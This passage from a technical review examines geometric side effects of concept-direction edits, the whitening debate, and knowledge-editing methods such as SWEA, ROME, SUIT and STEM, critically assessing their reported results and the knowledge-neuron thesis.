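where u is the direction d scaled to length 1. They also made the opposite edit by subtracting the same amount. They chose 0.35 because early tests suggested that the model stayed coherent and the word kept its basic meaning. If the word starts at right angles to u, its new vector has a cosine of 0.94 with the old one and 0.33 with u.

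To measure the effect, they asked the model which of two antonyms it associated more with the word. For example, they moved "winter" towards "beautiful" and asked whether "winter" was more "kind" or "cruel". They compared the probabilities of the two answers, averaging over all ten antonym pairs and both orders of each pair.

Editing the vector for "winter" to make it more beautiful also made it more kind. Across all pairs of scales, the effect on the scale that wasn't being edited grew roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two directions. In the smallest model, this effect averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. The effects were smaller in the two larger Gemma models, but the relationship was still clear.

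Simple geometry predicts this pattern. Moving a vector by an amount t along u changes its reading along another direction v, also of length 1, by

t × (u · v)

If u · v is 0.3, the edit that raises a word's score on "beautiful" from 0 to 0.33 also raises its score on "kind" from 0 to about 0.1.

However, the geometry may not be the whole cause. The model was trained on many texts in which beautiful things are also kind, so its later layers might link beauty to kindness even if the two directions were at right angles. Such links would probably be strongest for the same pairs of scales that have high cosines. To separate the two explanations, one could move "winter" only along the part of "beautiful" that is at right angles to "kind" and check whether its kindness still rises.

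### The dispute over whitening

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) proposed a way to avoid side effects. They call two concepts causally separable if each can change without the other. For example, gender and language are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

Their method edits the final stream vector, h, just before the model uses the output table to score the next token. Let r(queen) be the table's row for "queen". Adding δ to h changes the log odds of "queen" over "king" by

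δ · (r(queen) − r(king))

An edit to a vector h that changes gender but not capitalisation should raise the dot product of h with the gender difference (the gender score) and leave its dot product with the difference between "King" and "king" (the capitalisation score) unchanged. Suppose the gender difference is (1, 0) and the capitalisation difference is (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) to h raises the gender score by 1 but also raises the capitalisation score by 0.6. Adding (1, −0.75) also raises the gender score by 1 but leaves the capitalisation score unchanged, so the gender difference itself is not the best direction for the edit.

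With thousands of coordinates, nobody can list every concept that an edit should leave alone. Park and colleagues estimate the correction from the vocabulary instead. If Σ is the covariance matrix of all the rows in the output table, the edit for a concept with direction u is

δ = Σ⁻¹ u

In the small example, if the rows are independent mixes of the two differences with equal variance, this formula gives exactly (1, −0.75). It is equivalent to whitening the rows first, as ICA does with word vectors. The formula assumes that knowing a random vocabulary word's value on one separable concept reveals little about its value on another.

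They tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with 15 sentence openings that call for "king", such as "Long live the". The gender edit raised the odds of "queen" over "king" and left the odds of "King" over "king" nearly unchanged. At higher strengths, "queen" became the model's top choice after "Long live the", and "king" dropped out of the top five. This is strong evidence that a hand edit can change one property of a word and leave another nearly unchanged, at least for these words at the very end of the model, where scores depend linearly on h. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, stress that the theory covers only this last layer.

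Kozlowski and colleagues found that whitening the token embeddings lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. They conclude that the overlap between directions reflects real links in meaning and that removing it distorts the concepts.

The two results are compatible. Park and colleagues mostly studied properties such as grammar, capitalisation and translation, for which their assumption is plausible, but it is much less plausible for kindness and beauty. Kozlowski and colleagues found that positions on their scales were correlated across the model's entire vocabulary, so a random word's position on one scale can often be used to help predict its position on another.

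The 20% fall is weaker evidence about editing, because Kozlowski and colleagues compared whitened and ordinary vectors only on the ratings. We don't know whether whitening would have reduced the side effects on "winter". Whitening may also have lowered the correlations without removing any shared meaning, because it enlarges the axes along which words vary least, and those axes may contain mostly noise.

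Near-zero cosines after whitening are also weak evidence that an edit will leave other properties unchanged. According to Lee and colleagues, whitening can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that a cosine depends on the researcher's choice of geometry, and that directions for reading a property and directions for changing it behave differently when the axes change. The evidence for the "queen" edit avoids both problems because it comes from the model's output probabilities.

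In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) have since developed another edit for vectors used directly to compute these output probabilities. They prove that it changes the target concept while keeping changes to other concepts as small as possible, though not necessarily zero.

### When meanings overlap

If two directions overlap only a little, an editor can remove the overlap by hand. Instead of moving along u, the editor moves along

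u − (u · v) v

This leaves the reading along v unchanged and keeps a fraction 1 − (u · v)² of the effect on u. The edit keeps 91% of its effect when the cosine between u and v is 0.3, but only 19% when it is 0.9. A larger step can make up for the loss, but it also moves the vector further in other directions.

Experiments on personality traits edit contextual vectors while a model is writing, so they are only indirect evidence about token embeddings. In *PERSONA* (2026), the directions for "nervous" and "careless" had a correlation of 0.6, and making a model more nervous increased its carelessness by 18% as much as its nervousness. This side effect may be acceptable for many purposes. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) corrected only pairs of trait directions with a cosine above 0.5, because forcing all of them to be orthogonal made the edits much less effective.

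Some combinations of properties are impossible whatever the geometry. Park and colleagues give the example of changing a word from English to French and from English to Russian, which can't be done independently because the results exclude each other. Other combinations are possible but rare. A word can be beautiful and cruel, so an editor could reasonably try to raise beauty while holding kindness fixed. But people's ratings of beauty and kindness are linked, and it isn't clear how much of "beautiful" should remain after removing everything it shares with "kind", "good" and "gentle".

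A hand edit is most likely to change only the intended property when many pairs of words differ in little else, as with capitalisation. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes a harder case, warmth and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Some examples that the researchers wrote to show only one of these traits showed both. Even after they made the two directions orthogonal, hardly any examples were warm without being sycophantic. With so few such examples, an editor can't easily tell which part of the warmth direction represents warmth alone.

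## Editing a vector by optimisation

Suppose France moved its capital to Lyon, and someone wanted a language model to complete "The capital of France is" with "Lyon". Nobody knows which coordinates of the vector for "France" to change. Computing a direction from examples, as with gender, would require many pairs of countries that differ only in whether Lyon is their capital, and no such pairs exist.

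An editor can instead use an optimiser to find the change. The editor adds a vector of adjustable numbers to one of the model's vectors, measures the probability of "Lyon", and adjusts the numbers by gradient descent until the model answers "Lyon".

### From unreadable coordinates to optimisation

In *SWEA* (2024, published at AAAI in 2025), Li, Li and colleagues assume that the token embeddings of a name trigger the facts a model has learned about it, and that certain coordinates trigger certain facts. In their illustration, coordinates 26, 123, 336 and 1024 of "Beijing" correspond to the fact that Beijing is the capital of China. The most direct edit would change only those four numbers, but researchers can't yet say what each coordinate represents, so Li and colleagues optimise a vector that covers the whole embedding.

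A successful edit is not evidence for their assumption that facts have their own coordinates, because gradient descent could find an edit even if the assumption were false. The fact could instead be spread over all the coordinates, or the embedding could serve only as an address that later layers use to look the fact up.

Optimisation would still be necessary even if the coordinates were readable. Someone who knew that coordinate 26 held a country's capital would still have to find the value that stands for Lyon, which depends on how later layers use that coordinate. The gradient is more directly useful because it shows which way to move each of the 4,096 coordinates of a token embedding in Llama-2 7B to make "Lyon" more probable. Like saliency scores, the gradient is reliable only for small changes, so the optimiser takes a short step and then recomputes it.

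The argument therefore shows that an editor can manage without readable coordinates, but not that optimisation is the only way to do so.

### Gradient descent on rotated axes

Let e be the vector that the editor adds, g the gradient of the loss, and η the step size. Plain gradient descent replaces e with e − ηg. If someone rotates the whole model by Q, as in the earlier proof for the residual stream, e becomes eQ and the gradient becomes gQ. The next step gives

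eQ − η gQ = (e − ηg)Q

which is the original result, rotated. If the edit starts at zero, it has the same starting point on every set of axes. The two edits then remain rotated copies of each other after any number of steps, and the two edited models give the same answers. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* proves this property for gradient descent in general. Penalising the length of e or a change in the model's output doesn't affect the result, because rotation preserves both. A separate limit on each coordinate would.

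In the king and queen example, a step of gradient descent leads to the same point on either set of axes. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance to "queen" and the step size is 0.5. On the royal and male axes, "king" is (1, 1) and the gradient is (0, 2), so the first step leads to (1, 0). After the 45-degree rotation, "king" is (0, 1.41) and the gradient is (−1.41, 1.41), so the first step leads to (0.71, 0.71), which is the same point in rotated coordinates. Changing one coordinate by hand failed on the rotated axes because both had to change. Gradient descent changes both, and nobody needs to know what either coordinate means.

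Adam breaks this exact equivalence, because it rescales each coordinate separately. *Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (2026) writes out its update, in which m is a running average of the gradients and s is a running average of their squares:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

s ← β₂s + (1 − β₂)g²

e ← e − η m̂ / (√ŝ + ε)

Here m̂ and ŝ are m and s corrected for their starting values, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the king and queen example, Adam's first step moves "king" by 0.5 on the original axes and by 0.71 after the rotation.

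The direction can change as well. Suppose the gradient is 1 on one coordinate and 0.01 on each of the other 4,095. With gradient descent, those 4,095 coordinates account for 29% of the squared length of the first step. Adam's first step moves every coordinate by about the same amount, so they account for more than 99.9%. With Adam, most of the change would go into coordinates that barely affect the answer "Lyon" but may affect other things.

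Singh shows that a version of Adam that uses one shared scale for all the numbers restores the equivalence.

Adam doesn't need readable axes either. Randomly rotating all of GPT-2's parameters slows its training with Adam. But *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* reports that training was faster than on the standard axes when each layer's parameters were rotated to axes computed from its gradients, without regard to meaning. These experiments trained whole models, so they don't show how much the choice of axes affects a single edit.

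### Adding a vector to a name

Li and colleagues call their framework Subject Word Embedding Altering (SWEA). It works in five steps:

1. The editor gives each token of the name an adjustable vector. "San Francisco" has two tokens in their example, so it gets two vectors.
2. An optimiser adjusts these vectors for 25 steps to make the new answer more probable.
3. A suppression step subtracts part of the original embedding at selected coordinates.
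4. The program stores the result under the name's token indices, which for "San Francisco" are 2986 and 6033.
5. When a prompt contains that sequence of indices, the program adds the stored vectors to the token embeddings before the first layer. If several stored names match, it uses the longest.

Only the suppression step treats particular coordinates as special. The loss in the second step is

α × D(P[y | X], P[y | X†]) + (β/n) × sum over j of −log P[y′ | prefix_j, X†]

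X is the prompt's sequence of token embeddings, and X† is the same sequence with the adjustable vectors added to the name's embeddings. The old answer is y and the new one is y′. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they become more different. The first term therefore discourages unnecessary changes. The second term is large when the new answer is improbable. It is 4.6 if "Lyon" has a probability of 1%, 0.69 at 50% and 0.01 at 99%.

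The n prefixes are text that the model itself generated. Placing them before the prompt makes the optimiser find a vector that works in many contexts, not only at the start of a text. Li and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 1, which gives the new answer more weight than the penalty. They also limit the size of the vectors. They report a learning rate of 0.02 but don't name the optimiser, so it isn't clear whether their edits depend on the axes as Adam's would.

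SWEA never changes the model's weights, and deleting the stored vectors reverses the edit. Because it stores the vectors under the whole sequence of tokens, it adds its vector to "San" only when "Francisco" follows. Editing the row for "San" in the embedding table would also affect "San Diego".

### Ten thousand edits

Li and colleagues tested SWEA on CounterFact, a set of false statements for editing methods to insert into a model, for example that the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux is English. They made 10,000 edits to GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 10,000 to Llama-2 (7 billion). Efficacy is the success rate on the edited prompt, generalisation the rate on rewordings of it, and specificity the rate on unedited facts. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. MEMIT and PMET are earlier methods that change the model's weights.

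| Model | Method | Score | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | No edit | 22.4 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 85.8 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| GPT-J | PMET | 86.2 | 99.5 | 92.8 | 71.4 |
| GPT-J | SWEA | 91.2 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 79.0 |
| Llama-2 | No edit | 20.5 | 14.8 | 15.0 | 82.4 |
| Llama-2 | MEMIT | 69.6 | 81.5 | 55.4 | 78.3 |
| Llama-2 | PMET | 83.2 | 97.1 | 87.8 | 69.5 |
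| Llama-2 | SWEA | 89.6 | 98.4 | 93.5 | 79.3 |

SWEA had the highest overall score on both models. It also took 48% less time than MEMIT on GPT-J and 18% less on Llama-2. This is strong evidence that an optimised change to a name's token embeddings can change how a model completes a sentence about whatever the name refers to.

The test may be lenient, though. An unedited GPT-J already succeeds on 15.2% of the edits, which suggests that an edit counts as successful whenever the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the model would write something else. The advantage was also much smaller on zsRE, a question-answering dataset, where SWEA scored 51.0 on GPT-J and MEMIT scored 50.2. On Llama-2, SWEA scored 25.5 and PMET scored 23.9.

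SWEA did less well in an outside test. In a Japanese paper, Kitajima and Inoue (2026) used it to add facts that Llama-2-7B-Chat lacked, such as the name of a magazine's editor. It succeeded on 86.7% of these facts. They compared this with published results for other methods, including 97.2% for ROME, an earlier method that edits weights, and 100% for two forms of fine-tuning. Adding a new fact may be harder than replacing an old one, but ROME's result shows that the facts could be added.

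### Other facts about the same name

CounterFact's specificity score mostly measures whether an edit affects other names. SWEA has an advantage here because it doesn't change how the model processes prompts without an edited name. The fall from 83.5% to 79.0% on GPT-J must therefore come from prompts that contain an edited name, presumably because some of the 10,000 edits change names that appear in other edits' test prompts.

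In a harder test, Li and colleagues checked whether a model still answers correctly about a name's other facts after one is edited, such as France's rivers, president and language after an edit to its capital. They used about 2,200 edits from another dataset, RippleEdits, which has one part with random facts and another with facts about popular subjects. The table gives accuracy on unedited facts about the edited name.

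| Model and facts | ROME | MEMIT | SWEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, random | 44% | 48% | 41% |
| GPT-J, popular | 30% | 33% | 29% |
| Llama-2, random | 52% | 67% | 55% |
| Llama-2, popular | 32% | 56% | 37% |

SWEA protected these facts less well than MEMIT in all four comparisons. Every method did poorly, given that the researchers had first filtered the dataset to keep only facts that the models knew.

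Li and colleagues suspect that optimisation introduces unintended knowledge. In their example, a model edited to make Beijing the capital of France might also name the Eiffel Tower as Beijing's most famous tourist attraction. They don't report a model doing this, but it could happen because the loss measures predictions about the capital. Any change that makes "France" a more probable answer lowers the loss, including one that makes Beijing more French in general.

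The program also adds the same vector to "Beijing" whether the prompt asks about the capital or about landmarks. The answer about landmarks therefore stays unchanged only if the later layers don't use the vector in that context, and nothing in the loss trains the vector for this.

Kitajima and Inoue's results support this. SWEA left unrelated knowledge intact in 56.6% of their tests, slightly better than ROME's 54.8%. SWEA can't alter a prompt that contains no edited name, so the damage must have occurred in prompts that did contain one. SERAC, which sends prompts about edited facts to a separate model, scored 100%.

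### When the name is missing

SWEA has no effect on a prompt that refers to the edited subject without naming it. After an edit to "France", the prompt "The capital of the country that Macron leads is" would still produce "Paris", because the program finds no match for "France" in the prompt. The edit also works in only one direction. If an edit to "Beijing" makes the model treat it as the capital of France, a prompt about the capital of France still gets its old answer unless it mentions Beijing.

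The published procedure searches the prompt but skips the stage in which the model generates new tokens, so an edit apparently would not apply to a name that the model writes in its answer.

SWEA's results on aliases seem to conflict with this limit. On questions that replaced the edited name with an alias, it scored 100% on GPT-J, and on Llama-2 it scored 100% for random facts and 81% for popular ones. Exact matching should fail on an alias with different tokens, so perhaps many of the aliases contained the original name.

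### How much one vector can hold

An optimised vector can store far more than one new answer. In *Memory Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2025) added a new token to a model's vocabulary and gave it a random embedding. They then trained only that embedding until the model reproduced a chosen text after reading the token. The loss was the average of −log P over the tokens of the text.

Llama 3.1 8B reproduced all 20 texts in each of three sets, including a set of Spanish website passages that averaged 237 tokens. Training took about 700 steps per text for a set of English passages averaging 213 tokens. Among smaller models, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 reproduced 7 of these 20 English passages, the 1-billion-parameter version reproduced one, and GPT-2 reproduced none.

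The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so identifying one takes at most 17 bits. A 237-token text therefore takes at most about 4,000 bits, or roughly one for each of the embedding's 4,096 coordinates. It actually takes fewer, because the model can predict much of the text from what comes before. Even so, replacing "Paris" with "Lyon" takes only a token or two, so the vector has plenty of room for unwanted content.

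This result shows what a vector can hold after much heavier optimisation than a typical edit uses. Sastre and Rosá trained on a single text for up to 3,000 steps, with a learning rate of 5 for the largest model. Li and colleagues took 25 steps at 0.02 and limited the size of the vector, which should keep the edit much closer to the original embedding. Sastre and Rosá also couldn't get the models to use the stored text for anything except repeating it, so an embedding that makes a model recite a paragraph about Lyon may be useless for answering questions about Lyon.

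### Optimising a vector deeper in the network

SWEA's search resembles one that Meng and colleagues had introduced in 2022 with ROME, which edits a vector in a middle layer. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, explain how methods of this family work. They treat one matrix W in a feed-forward block as a memory. When the model reaches the last token of a name, such as "rome" in "Chrome", the block has computed a vector k, called the key. Multiplying it by the matrix gives another vector, called the value:

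Wk = v

The key is supposed to identify the name, and the value to hold facts about it. To make the model complete "Chrome was developed by" with "Apple", the editor uses gradient descent to find a new value v* that makes "Apple" probable. As in SWEA, the loss includes penalties to limit other changes. One penalises the length of the change to the value, and another penalises divergence between the model's old and new predictions for a neutral prompt such as "Chrome is a".

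The editor then changes the matrix so that the old key produces the new value. The simplest update adds

Δ = (v* − v)kᵀ / (k · k)

because Δk is then exactly v* − v. The edit is permanent and needs no stored vectors or matching of names. But another name with a key k₂ also passes through the new matrix, and its value changes by

(v* − v) × (k₂ · k) / (k · k)

If the last fraction is 0.3, the other name receives 30% of the edit. ROME's own formula also uses statistics about keys from ordinary text, which reduces this leakage.

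Moving the optimised vector deeper into the model doesn't protect other facts about the same name. In an example from *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), ROME changes the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to British, and the edited model then gives British answers about his wife and other relationships too. Liu and colleagues attribute this to making the edit at the name. In "Marco Reus is a citizen of", the model processes the name before it reads which fact the prompt asks for, so the edit applies to every fact about him.

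To fix this, they edit at the last token of the relation, here "of", in a later layer. At first the edit also affected the citizenship of other people, so they added a term to the optimisation to keep different names apart. With this term, their method beat earlier ones by more than 30% on unrelated facts about the edited name. An editor can therefore choose where to place an optimised vector according to which side effect matters most to avoid.

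### Narrowing the search

SUIT, presented at ICLR 2026, tries to reduce side effects by restricting both vectors. To restrict the key, Park and colleagues collected the keys of 10,000 names and found the directions that account for most of their combined squared length. These directions carry what many names have in common, such as being a proper noun. Removing them from the key of "Chrome" reduces its overlap with the keys of other names, so the edit affects those names less.

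For the value, SUIT replaces the free vector with a change to the residual stream h that uses only two directions of length 1. One, w₁, is supposed to favour the new answer, and the other, w₂, the old one. The change is

δ = (h · w₂ − h · w₁)w₁ + (h · w₁ − h · w₂)w₂

If h has a component of 1 along the "Apple" direction and 5 along the "Google" direction, the change adds 4 to the first component and subtracts 4 from the second. This swaps the two components exactly if the directions are at right angles, which a penalty in the loss encourages.

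The restriction on the value is looser than it sounds. Nobody knows the two directions in advance, so an optimiser has to find them for each edit, and each has thousands of coordinates. The formula also simplifies to

δ = (h · w₂ − h · w₁)(w₁ − w₂)

When the directions are at right angles to each other, this is a reflection, which leaves the length of h unchanged. An optimiser can reach any vector of that length by choosing suitable directions, so the value restriction mainly stops the edit from changing h's length.

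Results for Llama 3 8B after 1,000 edits fit this interpretation. AlphaEdit, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, limits how the matrix can change but does not constrain the key or value.

| Method | Score | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 55.8 | 97.3 | 88.7 | 31.0 |
| SUIT, restricted key only | 82.2 | 96.4 | 77.9 | 74.7 |
| SUIT, restricted value only | 68.3 | 99.7 | 83.8 | 44.6 |
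| SUIT, both | 86.8 | 99.7 | 90.3 | 74.2 |

Restricting only the key raised specificity by 43.7 points, while restricting only the value raised it by 13.6. These scores aren't comparable with SWEA's, because Park and colleagues kept only facts the model already knew and required it to generate the new answer. Specificity again measures leakage to other names, so it doesn't show whether Chrome keeps its other properties.

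Park and colleagues also split an ordinary optimised vector into two parts. The part in the plane of w₁ and w₂ had 24% of the squared length, and adding it alone gave the new answer an average probability of 0.67. Adding only the other part, which had the remaining 76%, gave 0.59. They conclude that the first part is more effective for its size, which is true, but the second part works nearly as well. Two perpendicular changes can therefore both produce the new answer, so the vector an optimiser finds is not the only one that could make the edit. The roles of w₁ and w₂ also overlapped, since each raised the score of "Apple" and lowered that of "Google".

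### Swapping whole vectors

Some edits need neither readable coordinates nor optimisation, because another name already has the vector that the editor wants. Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, designed a transformer that makes such exchanges possible. In an ordinary feed-forward block, one matrix multiplies the current contextual vector to produce a longer vector. In some of its layers, STEM replaces this matrix with a table that has one row for each token. If x is the contextual vector and U[t] is the row for token t, the block computes

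W_d (SiLU(W_g x) ⊙ U[t])

W_g and W_d are ordinary weight matrices, SiLU is a nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Context still affects the result through x, but every occurrence of "Spain" uses the same rows.

Sadhukhan and colleagues replaced the rows for "Spain" with those for "Germany" in every layer that has such a table. They left the prompt and the ordinary token embedding for "Spain" unchanged. The most probable completion of "The capital of Spain is" still changed from Madrid to Berlin, and the model's leading predictions closely matched those for a prompt about Germany.

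When the two names have different numbers of tokens, the editor can repeat the shorter name's rows, add padding, leave out less informative tokens, or use the average of the new name's rows in every position. With such a replacement, a prompt about the United States of America produced a paragraph about Prague. Replacing "United States" with "California" produced one about Sacramento.

These are demonstrations on chosen examples. Sadhukhan and colleagues describe the side effects as small but report no score for unedited facts. They tested the design only in models of 350 million and 1 billion parameters. The method also doesn't work on an existing model such as Llama-2, which has no such tables.

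The swap also changes much more than the capital. It replaces everything that the rows for "Spain" contribute, so a model that now gives Berlin as Spain's capital may also give Spain Germany's rivers and climate. A swap also requires another row that already contains the desired fact. It couldn't make Lyon the capital of France, because no country has Lyon as its capital.

Optimisation requires only access to the model's gradients and a way to measure whether the output is right. It needs no donor or matched examples, so it is the general fallback when coordinates have no known meaning. For a property such as gender or capitalisation, however, a direction computed from word pairs is easier to inspect and can be used on many words at once.

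## Whether single facts sit in identifiable coordinates

SWEA's optimiser changes every coordinate of a name's token embeddings. The suppression step that follows picks out the coordinates that supposedly carry the old fact, which Li and colleagues call knowledge embedding dimensions. The four example coordinates they give for "Beijing" are attributed to "Nvidia" in the last version of the paper, so they only illustrate the idea.

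### How SWEA selects coordinates

After optimisation, the added vector pushes the model towards the new answer, but the original embedding still pushes it towards the old one. SWEA's suppression step is meant to resolve this conflict by finding the coordinates that contribute most to the old answer and weakening them.

It finds them by attribution. Let x be the embedding of one token in the name, and P the probability of the old answer. The score of coordinate j is

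(x_j / 20) × sum over k = 1 to 20 of ∂P/∂x_j at the point (k/20)x

The program shrinks the embedding to a twentieth of its size, computes the gradient, and repeats this at two twentieths, three twentieths and so on up to the full vector. For each coordinate, it then multiplies the average gradient by the coordinate's value. A saliency score uses only the gradient at the full vector, which can be close to zero when the model already gives the answer a probability near 1. Averaging over the whole path avoids this problem. By the chain rule, the scores of all the coordinates add up to approximately P(x) − P(0). If the old answer has a probability of 0.7 with the full embedding and 0.1 with a vector of zeros, the scores add up to about 0.6.

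The program selects every coordinate whose score is above 0.35 times the highest score. If e is the optimised vector, and m_j is 1 for selected coordinates and 0 for the rest, the stored vector is

e_j − γ m_j x_j

Li and colleagues set γ to 0.5, so adding this vector to the embedding halves each selected coordinate and leaves the others unchanged.

A relative cut-off always selects something, because the coordinate with the highest score passes if its score is positive. Even if no coordinate were special, and the 4,096 values and their average gradients were independent draws from normal distributions, about 90 coordinates would pass. Finding knowledge embedding dimensions this way is therefore no evidence that they exist in any meaningful sense.

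Starting from zero can also mislead, as it can in erasure, because a coordinate that the model uses as a constant can get a high score even though it carries no information about Beijing.

### The selection on rotated axes

The selected coordinates also depend on the choice of axes. Suppose "king" is at (1, 1) on the royal and male axes, and the probability of some answer is 0.4 times the royal coordinate. The gradient is (0.4, 0), so the attribution scores are 0.4 for royal and 0 for male. SWEA would select the royal coordinate and halve it, which moves "king" to (0.5, 1).

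After the 45-degree rotation, "king" is (0, 1.41) and the gradient is (0.28, 0.28). The scores are 0 and 0.4, so SWEA would select the second coordinate and halve it, giving (0, 0.71), which is (0.5, 0.5) on the original axes. The probability of the answer falls by 0.2 on either set of axes, but on the rotated axes suppression also halves the word's maleness, which is unrelated to the answer.

Gradient descent produces the same edit whichever axes are used to describe the embeddings, but the result of the suppression step depends on that choice. Even if Adam favours some axes of the token embeddings, nothing in its update would make those axes separate one fact about a name from another.

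### What suppression adds

Li and colleagues tested the step by leaving it out. The table gives accuracy on RippleEdits, averaged across five measures, including questions that require reasoning from the edited fact and questions about other facts associated with the name.

| Model and facts | With suppression | Without suppression |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, random | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| GPT-J, popular | 0.54 | 0.44 |
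| Llama-2, random | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Llama-2, popular | 0.43 | 0.42 |

Suppression appears to help considerably on GPT-J and hardly at all on Llama-2, but the GPT-J results contain two anomalies. On random facts, the five scores for SWEA without suppression (0.60, 0.47, 0.25, 0.84 and 0.48) are identical to the paper's scores for MEMIT. One row is probably a copy of the other, so the true effect of suppression on these facts is uncertain. On popular facts, the scores for the full SWEA method differ between the paper's main comparison and its test of suppression.

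A further test varied the strength of suppression, γ, on GPT-J. The row for γ = 0 again repeats MEMIT's scores.

| γ | Average | Two-step questions with the name in the middle | Other facts about the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

Accuracy on the two-step questions jumps from 0.19 to 0.63 and then falls back to 0.15, whereas we would expect the scores to change gradually if suppression gradually removed an old fact. This measure accounts for about two-thirds of the difference between γ = 0.5 and γ = 0. It is also the measure SWEA should affect least, because a question with the name in the middle typically refers to it only indirectly, and SWEA does nothing when the name is missing from the prompt.

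Li and colleagues also varied the cut-off on CounterFact from 0 to 0.55, and the overall score stayed between 92.9 and 93.1. A cut-off of 0 suppresses every coordinate with a positive score, which could be about half of them. So on this dataset, either suppression itself or the choice of coordinates to suppress has little effect on the overall score.

The paper leaves out three comparisons that would test the assumption more directly:

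- **Random coordinates.** Halving equally many randomly chosen coordinates might weaken the old answer just as well.
- **Rotated axes.** If the method works equally well after a random rotation of the model, the original coordinates have no special role.
- **Selected coordinates only.** An optimiser could be allowed to change only the selected coordinates. If they carry the fact, this should protect the name's other facts better than an edit through an equally large random set.

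Another useful test would compare the coordinates selected for two facts about the same name, such as France's capital and its president. If the two sets are mostly the same, the coordinates aren't specific to either fact.

### Knowledge neurons

SWEA takes its attribution method from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021), which used it to score neurons inside BERT's feed-forward blocks. The axes matter to the computation there, so the objection about rotation doesn't apply. A positive result for those neurons therefore doesn't carry over to token embeddings.

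The method starts from a sentence with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". For each of BERT's 36,864 feed-forward neurons, it raises the neuron from zero to its usual value in 20 steps and adds up the effect on the probability of the correct answer. As the formula is written, only that neuron changes, so its score is approximately how much the probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero. Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored above 0.2 times the maximum.

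They then repeated the search with about nine wordings of the same fact and kept only the neurons that most of the wordings had in common, which SWEA doesn't do. This filter should remove neurons that respond to a particular phrase. They adjusted the share of wordings a neuron had to appear in until each relation (a type of fact, such as "capital of") averaged between two and five neurons per fact. The reported overall average of 4.13 therefore results partly from this adjustment and doesn't show how many neurons a fact needs.

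Dai and colleagues found that setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, for example from 0.60 to about 0.43. Doubling their values raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen only for high activity had almost no effect. The fact's neurons also responded to ordinary web text that expressed the fact. Their average activity was 0.485 in texts that mentioned both parts of the fact and 0.019 in texts selected only for mentioning the subject.

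To replace a fact, they changed what its neurons write to the residual stream, subtracting the embedding of the old answer and adding eight times the embedding of the new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, but never when they made the same change to the same number of random neurons. SWEA lacks this control. The result is good evidence that attribution finds neurons with an unusual influence on the answer, but not strong evidence that those neurons store the fact, because any neuron that becomes active on the right prompts could deliver a new answer written into its output.

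Some of these neurons seem to belong to a relation instead of a single fact. Two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 neurons, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. When Dai and colleagues silenced the 20 most common neurons for places of birth, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts) roughly doubled on that relation and rose by 1.1% on others. So the neurons can be quite specific to a type of fact, but this test doesn't separate one person's birthplace from another's.

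### Grammar neurons and shared neurons

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". The plural neuron appeared in every test pair that contained a plural word. Grammatical number therefore looks at least as localised as a fact, although few people would call it knowledge about the world.

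The plural neuron also doesn't follow the grammatical rule exactly. Silencing it lowered the probability of "these" and "several", but also of "scattered", which occurs more often with plurals but can describe a singular noun ("scattered rioting"). Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons hold patterns of word use, and they call the theory that these neurons store knowledge "at best, an oversimplification". Editing the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. An earlier evaluation of the method on facts, in two larger models, found success rates between 1.7% and 47.9%.

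Balogh (2026) objects more directly in *Darkness Visible*, arguing that attribution "conflates influence with storage". He applied attribution to the last feed-forward block of the smallest GPT-2 model, using 20 prompts about different facts. Eight neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, so they can't be specific to any one fact. Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. According to Balogh, these neurons push the model towards common function words.

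This is a serious problem for the method in that layer, but it can't explain most of the BERT results. If BERT's knowledge neurons were equally general, facts with different relations would have shared far more than 0.09 neurons. Balogh leaves open whether BERT's neurons store facts. His result matters more for SWEA, which has no test of whether the coordinates selected for one fact also score highly for others.

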